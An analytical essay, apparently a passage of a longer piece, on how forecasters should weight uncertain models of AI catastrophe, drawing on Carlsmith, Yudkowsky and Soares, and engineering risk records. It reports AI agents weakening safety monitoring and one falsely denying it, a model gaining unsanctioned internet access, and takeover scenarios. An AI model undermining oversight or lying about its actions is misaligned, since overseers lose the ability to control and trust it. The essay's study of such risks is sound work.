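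Splitting the estimate into five stages invites the multiple-stage fallacy. Entering 50% at every stage gives 3.1%, close to Adelstein's answer, regardless of what the stages are. Harms would merge the five stages into two, whether people build superintelligence and whether it turns out badly if they do. Entering 50% at both gives 25%.

Harms also splits the fourth stage into steps and multiplies their probabilities, the same method that gave Adelstein his low estimate of doom. Adelstein gives a 60% chance that people shut the AI down at this stage. For that to happen, the AI has to do something scary, and people have to notice, join forces against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, and Adelstein's total estimate of doom rises to 4.4%.

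These figures don't yet include doubt about whether the five stages are the right ones. If Adelstein gave the stages a weight of 80%, his total would be 2.3% with a 1% fallback, 4.1% with a 10% fallback and 12.1% with a 50% fallback. Harms thinks Adelstein's own views should put him closer to Toby Ord, who is at about 10%. To reach 10% with a weight of 80%, Adelstein would need a fallback of about 40%. With a fallback of 20%, he would have to cut the weight to 57%. A general reminder that models can be wrong doesn't justify either choice. Harms names some routes to catastrophe that the stages handle badly, such as a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage while most other AI systems are well behaved, but he puts no probabilities on them.

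### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

The high case is harder to quantify. Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him, according to an excerpt on the Center for Genetics and Society's website. Harms says Yudkowsky opposes giving specific probabilities of doom, partly because his own have been so unstable. Harms guesses Yudkowsky would say about 99% if people build a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment.

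Yudkowsky and Soares say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the title of their book does not express complete certainty. They mean it the way someone shouts "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink a vial of poison. They expect everyone to die "with very high probability" if the international community fails to step in. This confidence applies only if people go ahead and build the AI, so they could still expect a ban to save us. Adelstein's figure of 2.6% includes the chance that people never build such systems, and it rises to 2.9% if they do.

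If a model that puts doom at 99% gets a weight of 80%, a 50% fallback lowers the total to 89%. A total of 99% would require a weight of 98%, even for a model that makes doom certain. With a 90% fallback, that required weight drops to 90%, and the model that puts doom at 99% still gives a total of 97% at a weight of 80%. Near-certainty about doom therefore relies heavily on the view that a good future is a narrow target, which is what could justify such a high fallback. A commenter on *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends Yudkowsky in roughly this way, arguing that other researchers are wrong to place substantial hope in unknown unknowns.

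The commenter was answering a reader who had wondered for years why Yudkowsky was so sure. The reader pointed out that plenty of researchers know of no alignment proposal they expect to work, yet don't conclude that the chance of doom is 99%. He had hoped the book would explain the difference, but he thought it didn't.

Harms replies that the book argues for a claim about AI, not for a particular level of confidence in it. He even thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made an error, because their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and a short book can't pass that on. So a reader can give the same model less weight than its authors do. If Yudkowsky gives the model 98% weight, a reader gives it 70%, and both use a 50% fallback, his total is 98% and the reader's is 84%. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*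 describes Yudkowsky's record of technological forecasts as mixed at best, which is one reason to give the model less weight.

Lawfare observes that his pessimism has stayed the same since 2022, although AI has changed a great deal. A forecaster who is rightly at 99% should expect to stay close to it, so this constancy isn't necessarily stubbornness. The chance that new evidence will ever bring such a forecaster down to 50% is at most 2%, since otherwise the estimate should already be below 99%.

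Allowing for doubt about their models doesn't bring Adelstein's and Yudkowsky's estimates much closer together. Suppose each gives his own model a weight of 80% and they agree on a fallback estimate of 30%. Adelstein's total is then 8% and Yudkowsky's is 85%. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 96 points to 77, and it would shrink by a fifth with any other shared fallback. The discount doesn't change the practical advice much either, since a friend whose vial has an 81% chance of killing him still needs a warning.

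### Has the author already allowed for being wrong?

A reader who gives another person's estimate less than full weight may be repeating a correction that the author has already made. Suppose Adelstein had given his model a weight of 80%, given the remaining 20% to a fallback estimate of 10%, and published the resulting 4.1%. A reader who mistook this for the product of his stage probabilities and applied the same correction would get 5.3%.

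In *Advancing Certainty*, the LessWrong writer komponisto argues that a model has to include the chance that it is wrong. On this view, a probability should express all of a person's evidence, including evidence about her own mistakes. If she thinks a figure is too extreme, she must have some reason, and that reason belongs in the original calculation rather than in a later adjustment.

This is right about the probability a person ends up with, but the figure people publish often comes from a narrower calculation. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends separately reporting a person's credence "by my lights", which is based on her own view of the evidence, and her credence all things considered, which also allows for what equally well-placed people think. In the essay's example, these are 80% and 60%. The first is usually more helpful to publish, because other people can combine several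 such views without counting anybody's opinion twice.

Adelstein's 2.6% looks like a figure of the first kind. It is the product of his stages, none of which covers the chance that the stages are wrong, and he says separately that he might be overconfident. Carlsmith's 5% is somewhere in between, since he tried to reflect his general doubts in the six premises. A reader who mixes in a 1% fallback because they think his model is too alarming would therefore repeat some of his work, while one who adjusts for routes that the premises exclude would repeat very little.

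### Does the discounting ever stop?

If the model might be wrong, so might the judgement that it deserves a weight of 80%. It seems the forecaster should discount again to allow for this, and then again to allow for errors in the second discount. Starting from Adelstein's 2.6% with a 10% fallback, the first discount gives 4.1%, the second 5.3% and the third 6.2%. After ten rounds the total is 9.2%, and further rounds bring it closer to 10%. By then the model has almost no influence on the answer, and a completely different model would have given about the same total.

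The second round is a mistake because the first 20% was already the probability that the model is inadequate for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of. The forecaster may well be unsure about the 80%. But if she thinks the right weight is equally likely to be 60% or 100%, the average is 80% and her total is still 4.1%, provided the fallback is the same in both cases. If she finds a reason to think 80% is too high, she should replace it with a lower weight and do the calculation once.

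Someone who still thinks each level of doubt deserves its own allowance can make each allowance smaller than the last. If each is a tenth of the one before (20%, 2%, 0.2%, and so on), the model keeps a weight of 78% however many levels she adds, and the total comes to 4.2%.

Ord and colleagues think the remaining chance of error is acceptable if it adds a small enough probability of catastrophe relative to what is at stake. AI forecasts are far from meeting that standard. If a model has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the fallback estimate of catastrophe in that case is 10%, the possible flaw adds two percentage points of risk. Adelstein regards a 2.6% risk as alarming.

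### Several arguments for the same conclusion

Using several independent arguments, as the safety study of the Large Hadron Collider did, reduces the chance of error. Suppose two arguments each put the probability of catastrophe at 99%, and either is sufficient alone. If each has an independent 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is 4%. With a fallback estimate of 50% for when the arguments fail, the total probability is 97%, compared with 89% for one argument. The same holds for reassuring arguments. With a 10% fallback, one argument for a 0.1% risk gives a total of 2.1%, and two independent ones give 0.5%.

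Arguments about AI are seldom that independent. If the second argument has a 60% chance of failing when the first one does, the chance that both fail is 12%, and the two arguments together give a 93% chance of doom. Yudkowsky and Soares have looked for solutions for years and found none, which is a good reason to think alignment is hard. But one wrong assumption about how AI systems will behave could have made many of the proposals look hopeless, so the failed proposals don't count as dozens of separate arguments for doom.

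Adelstein's case has a similar weakness. He describes several places where one can get off "the doom train", any of which would be enough for survival. Harms notices that some of the same hopes appear at more than one stop, so the stops are not independent arguments for optimism. At the third stage, for instance, Adelstein suggests directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour that developers want. But a forecaster only reaches that stage by supposing that such training has already failed. If that failure lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, the total doubles to 5.2%.

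Adelstein could reply that he did condition on the failure, and that 70% is his estimate after doing so. He also lists methods that would add something new, such as reading an AI's internal workings or using weaker AI systems to help with the research. Harms doubts that these will be ready in time. Here they disagree about alignment research, and no general rule about discounting will resolve that.

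### When a confident forecast is justified

Anyone who pulled every confident estimate towards 50% would do badly, because she would overestimate her chance of winning a lottery and buy tickets. A person's error rate sets a minimum for her probability of an event only if an error would make that event certain. A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* overlooked this condition in proposing that a person who makes one error in 100,000 calculations should never give a probability below 1 in 100,000. Another commenter found the flaw by considering a lottery. He might be only 90% sure of his calculations, but a mistake in them wouldn't make his ticket win. He would fall back on what everyone knows about lottery tickets, and still not buy one.

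The essay was partly a reply to Yudkowsky, who had been more cautious about extreme confidence. He doubted that he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto thinks this picture is misleading, because anyone making statements for months would make mistakes from exhaustion. He suggests instead imagining that you program your whole picture of the world into a computer, which prints thousands of verdicts in a few minutes. Without errors from fatigue, extreme confidence seems less absurd.

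He also objects to citing Lord Kelvin whenever a scientist is very sure of something. He argues that we know what Kelvin got wrong and can avoid that mistake in our own reasoning, so his failure is weaker evidence about our own reliability. This is fair, but it only works for errors that somebody has already found. Kelvin couldn't have corrected for radioactivity by studying the mistakes of earlier physicists. In AI forecasting, nobody has yet been able to look back at a superintelligence and see which assumptions failed.

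Yudkowsky and Soares think their book's claim is the kind that can be held with so much confidence. According to their *Resources for Introduction*, the book's introduction has the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", and Harms reports that they count the title claim as an easy call. They don't count whether humanity will build such AI soon as one. The distinction is a good one, since people can often predict how something will end without being able to say when or by what steps. For example, a chess novice will lose to the best program, though nobody can say which move will beat him. But that prediction is safe because people have watched many such games, and nobody has watched a contest of the kind the book describes.

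Election forecasters can compare their estimates with results. In 2016 the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning, while Silver's site FiveThirtyEight gave her 60–70%. The Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* explained that a more conservative assumption would have lowered its figure to about 95%, and warned that probabilities above 90% are difficult to estimate. Giving the original model 80% of the weight and a 50% estimate the other 20% would have lowered the figure to about 89%.

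Clinton lost. FiveThirtyEight had given that result a 35% chance and the Princeton group 1.5%, taking the middle of each range, so the loss was 23 times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's figures. Someone who had trusted the two equally before the election should then have been about 96% confident in FiveThirtyEight. With the 95% figure, the ratio would have been only seven to one.

If people build superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment and nothing terrible happens, that outcome will favour Adelstein's view over Yudkowsky's by nearly a hundred to one, but it will come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it.

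## Where can the weights come from?

A forecaster's first model weights are judgements about which structure fits the world, and evidence should then correct them. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are her two rival structures and E is something she observes. Bayes's rule gives the new weight of the first structure:

P(M₁ | E) = P(E | M₁) × P(M₁) ÷ [P(E | M₁) × P(M₁) + P(E | M₂) × P(M₂)]

Evidence E raises a structure's weight if E was more likely under that structure than under its rival. Suppose the weights are 70% and 30%, and E is twice as likely under the second structure. Doubling the second weight gives 70 and 60, and rescaling the pair to sum to 100% gives about 54% and 46%. Another independent, equally strong piece of evidence for the second structure would bring the weights to about 37% and 63%. Even a dramatic event leaves the weights unchanged if both structures predicted it equally well.

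The forecaster with three structures can do the same. She gave 15% of the weight to the list of things that must all go right, and her total probability of catastrophe was 19%. Evidence twice as likely under that structure as under either of the other two would raise the structure's weight to 26%. If each structure's probability of catastrophe stayed the same, her total would also rise to 26%.

### Why early events barely move the weights

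A catastrophe would be the best evidence for distinguishing between the structures, but none has happened, and its absence so far is weak evidence. The list of things that must go right gives a 74% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Suppose two of those 74 percentage points fall before the end of 2026, and the other structures give almost no chance of catastrophe by then. Getting through 2026 safely then has a probability of 98% under the list and nearly 100% under the others, so it would lower the list's weight only from 15% to 14.7%.

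Smaller events do happen, but most structures predict them. Carlsmith's chain and Soares's list both suggest we should expect more capable AI, heavy investment and some misbehaviour along the way. Carlsmith expects "a good number of warning shots" before any really damaging failure. Suppose such incidents had an 80% chance of happening by now under his chain and a 90% chance under Soares's list. Seeing them would then move weights of 70% on the chain and 30% on the list to about 67% and 33%. Even this small shift depends on two figures that nobody wrote down in advance, and supporters of either structure can claim afterwards to have expected the incidents.

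Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the same problem. Nobody can validate a model of catastrophe without outcomes to compare it with, but people build these models to avoid those outcomes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers already measure how much access to an AI system helps novice hackers complete a challenge, and they could compare the result with the model's figure for that step. Such a test can correct the probability of a step, but it can't show whether catastrophe has to involve that step.

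### Carlsmith's premises in late 2026

Some of Carlsmith's premises are much closer to being settled than they were in 2021. Jackson and colleagues list the discovery of software vulnerabilities, social engineering and the autonomous execution of complex plans among the capabilities of large language models. Developers are competing to sell agents that can do such work. One can argue about whether today's agents fully meet the APS definition, but it has become hard to doubt that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, or that they will want to. If a forecaster sets the first two premises to 100% and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, she gets

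0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%,

nearly twice his original total.

She shouldn't just keep the other numbers, though. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty is an average over all the worlds in which APS systems become feasible before 2070 and people have strong incentives to build them. She has learned that she is in one where they arrive early and developers make them by training large language models. In explaining the 40%, Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling such systems' objectives. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had only a few of those years.

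Suppose the 40% came from a one-third chance of early arrival and a two-thirds chance of late arrival, with a 60% chance that alignment is much harder if arrival is early and a 30% chance if it is late. On learning that arrival is early, she should use 60%, and the total becomes 14.8%. But she may also have learned that language models are easier to direct than she had feared. If that lowered her probability for the premise to 20%, the total would be 4.9%, slightly below Carlsmith's initial estimate.

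The later stages need the same treatment. An early start leaves more than 40 years for something to go wrong before the 2070 deadline, and Carlsmith notes that conditioning on sufficiently advanced systems would raise his numbers. His 35% chance that no trillion-dollar failure occurs depends partly on people responding well to warning shots, which forecasters can now begin to watch.

### Evidence about a stage and evidence about the structure

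ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had, in two cases, taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. These cases bear on the alignment difficulty and power-seeking stages. They show that agents sometimes undermine oversight without being asked, though at a scale nowhere near a trillion dollars. But OpenAI found out, and in giving alignment difficulty a relatively low figure, Carlsmith assumes that developers will catch many problems by looking for them.

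Another incident is more relevant to the structure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Nobody had chosen to release that model, and accidental deployment is one of the routes that Carlsmith's premises leave out. The incident did not come close to a catastrophe, but it is a reason to slightly increase the allowance for that route.

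The pause itself is evidence about one stage of the estimate, because it shows a developer responding to a warning. The same is true of the decision by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November, to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. In Carlsmith's chain, a good enough response to early failures stops the catastrophe, so such decisions should lower the total probability somewhat. They should lower it less in a structure like Soares's, where one company's caution helps little if a careless company goes ahead. But a short pause by one developer is about as likely under either structure, so it is little help in deciding which is right.

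In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. For a forecaster who uses the four survival stories, if neither alignment nor oversight is yet doing much to prevent catastrophe, a safe 2026 is poor evidence that either will prevent one once AI is more capable.

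A critical review can also lower confidence in an argument without raising the risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models acting in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic also argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, this finding lowers the probability that the argument is sound. How much the risk estimate should rise depends on the fallback probability, which may still be small for a model already in use.

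### How often do risk models fail?

If a forecaster can't adjust the weights much in light of events, they might start from the track record of risk models in general. Ord and colleagues collected error rates for scientific work. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but in one statistical model the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Simple calculations go wrong too. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drugs they give, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

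If these rates applied to AI forecasts, a careful model would get a weight of around 99%, and doubt about structure would hardly matter. But the retraction rate is a minimum, because a retraction requires a serious flaw that other scientists notice, and arithmetic slips matter little in a six-step product. Engineering offers closer comparisons, because people in that field have modeled rare disasters and then seen what happened.

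#### The Space Shuttle

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote after the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, collects several other estimates, and collectSPACE reports the results of a later NASA study that looked back over the whole programme.

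| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, by 1986 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Consultants using engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Consultants using more data, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| Working engineers, by 1986 | 1 in 100 |
| NASA's first in-house risk model, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA's full models, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Looking back at flights 1–9 | 1 in 9 |
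| Looking back at flights 10–25 | 1 in 10 |

The estimates from 1995 onwards are for a safer vehicle than the one that flew in 1986. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly declined over the first 25 flights but eventually fell almost tenfold, mostly after engineers had learned from accidents what to fix.

Bayes's rule shows how much a single accident can shift the weights. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of that sequence is 0.99²⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.8%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it is about 0.001%, nearly 800 times lower. Someone who had put 90% on the managers' figure and 10% on the engineers' should then have cut the managers' share to about 1%. But the look-back figures give the same sequence a probability of about 0.7%, so the accident was no help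 in choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The look-back figures also imply that NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or those figures are somewhat too high.

There had also been warnings on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the erosion went a third of the way through the seal's radius, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Erosion was unlikely if the joint worked as designed and much more likely if nobody properly understood it, so each safe landing with eroded seals should have shifted weight away from the official model. The same reasoning applies to harmless incidents with AI agents, so a forecaster should ask whether her model led her to expect the incident, as well as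 whether it did damage.

#### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear record is longer but still contains few accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares the predictions of safety models with about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation. Even the less optimistic models implied only about one accident that damaged a reactor core, but three to five had occurred, depending on how one counts the reactors at Fukushima. The models implied about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity, but two to four had occurred.

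Sornette and colleagues warn that the numbers are too small for broad conclusions. The core-damage comparison is indeed weak, since three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8% of the time if the expected number were one. The comparison of releases is stronger, since two or more would happen by chance about once in 200 times if the expected number were 0.1. But it is a slightly unfair test of the models, because the predictions were for light-water reactors and the Chernobyl reactor was a different kind.

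Benjamin and colleagues looked at why the predictions failed. They count three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000, against a 1975 prediction of one in 20,000. Only Fukushima came from a type of risk that analysts had included. The Three Mile Island accident became serious mainly because operators lacked adequate instruments, and Chernobyl began with human errors beyond the scope of the models of the time. For the risks the models included, the record is one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. With so few accidents this could be chance, but it suggests that the analysts made reasonable estimates for the risks they included and left out other routes to an accident.

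#### How far does this carry over to AI?

Benjamin and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this record. For a complex system with little operating experience, the risks that engineers have missed or underrated are typically about four times as large as the ones they have counted, and up to nine times as large for new technology built under extreme time pressure. These ratios would raise Carlsmith's 5.1% to about 26% or 51%.

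That would misuse the rule, which assumes that the known risks have been fully assessed and that the assessment agrees with long experience of similar systems. No such experience exists for AI takeover. The rule also can't apply to every estimate, since multiplying 74% by five gives an impossible probability. It suits systems whose calculated risk is very small. People also tend to re-examine a risk model after an accident, so a collection of famous accidents overstates how often models fail.

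In other ways the engineers' task was easier, because they could test parts separately and learn from repeated flights. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can break a modern AI system into components with known failure rates, and that the system may find and exploit weaknesses its designers missed. A forecast of AI takeover should therefore get less weight than a reactor model. The engineering record doesn't show how much less, but it makes a 20% weight on "none of these" look modest.

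### What AI risk modellers do now

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the nuclear industry's methods to AI. Assessors work through a list of a system's features, such as its capabilities, domain knowledge and tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions.

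This mainly addresses omitted routes, because a systematic search makes assessors less likely to consider only the scenarios everyone already talks about. The search doesn't weigh one structure against another, and the bands may be too coarse to help. If each band covers a factor of ten, estimates of 20% and 74% fall into the same one. Bands that wide are more useful for rare events, where assessors need to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

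Jackson and colleagues drew their list of open problems partly from a workshop with 22 experts. They find that researchers on catastrophic AI risk disagree about the structure of scenarios as well as the numbers, but usually express this disagreement in prose or by describing several scenarios, and seldom assign probabilities to the alternatives. Researchers also have not agreed on which form of model, such as a fault tree or an event tree, suits each type of risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although a six-stage chain has 15 pairs of stages that could be correlated.

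The workshop expected the field to need several models rather than one, and Jackson and colleagues suggest combining them by Bayesian model averaging, as weather forecasters do. Weather forecasters can weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues list methods for combining models among the problems still to solve. They also suggest, more modestly, recording every assumption with its evidence and revising the model when something undermines an assumption. A forecaster who had done this with Carlsmith's chain in 2021 would now know which of her numbers depended on APS systems arriving late.

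### One number or a range?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, but none is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. She can derive it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and politics. Otherwise she can only offer her own judgement. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the 75th percentile of AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of expert forecasters' estimates, and few participants changed their minds.

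A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. Showing from the results that she is worse than a perfect forecaster would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. They also argue that governments that restrict people's freedom owe the public an explanation, and that a guess doesn't count as one. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions.

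Their criticism applies fully to model weights. No past cases or theory support a weight of 15% on Soares's kind of structure. The scoring example is less relevant, because it concerns telling 1% from much smaller risks. A few comparable events would be enough to tell 5% from 74%, but there are none.

However, a government can't avoid the problem by refusing to give a probability. Carlsmith observes that when people try to influence the future, their actions often express "bets" about it, even if they make no explicit forecast. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of catastrophe and would cost 1% of what a catastrophe would cost. Judged by expected costs, it is worth adopting if the risk is above 2%. A government that rejects it because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were below 2%, unless it doubts that the measure would work. This argument doesn't make the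 weights more reliable, and it leaves the question of public justification open, but it does mean that doing nothing also needs a justification.

In that example the forecaster does not need weights, because her three structures give 5%, 20% and 74%, all above 2%. If the measure cost 5% of the loss instead, it would be worth adopting only if the probability were above 10%, and one structure gives a figure below that threshold while the other two give figures above it. Reporting the range from 5% to 74% shows a policymaker which decisions depend on the choice of structure. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about priorities, that two models may give very different totals and still imply that the same safety measure would help most.

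Anyone can widen a bare range by adding an extreme structure that hardly anybody believes. Choosing which structures to include already involves weighting them, since any structure left out gets a weight of zero. A forecaster can make her weights explicit by publishing them alongside each structure's probability, so that readers can substitute their own weights. She can also give a range for the weights. If she gives the list of things that must go right a weight between 5% and 30%, and divides the rest between the other two structures in the same proportions as before, her total lies between 13% and 29%. That whole range is above 10%, so the measure with a 10% threshold is worth adopting.
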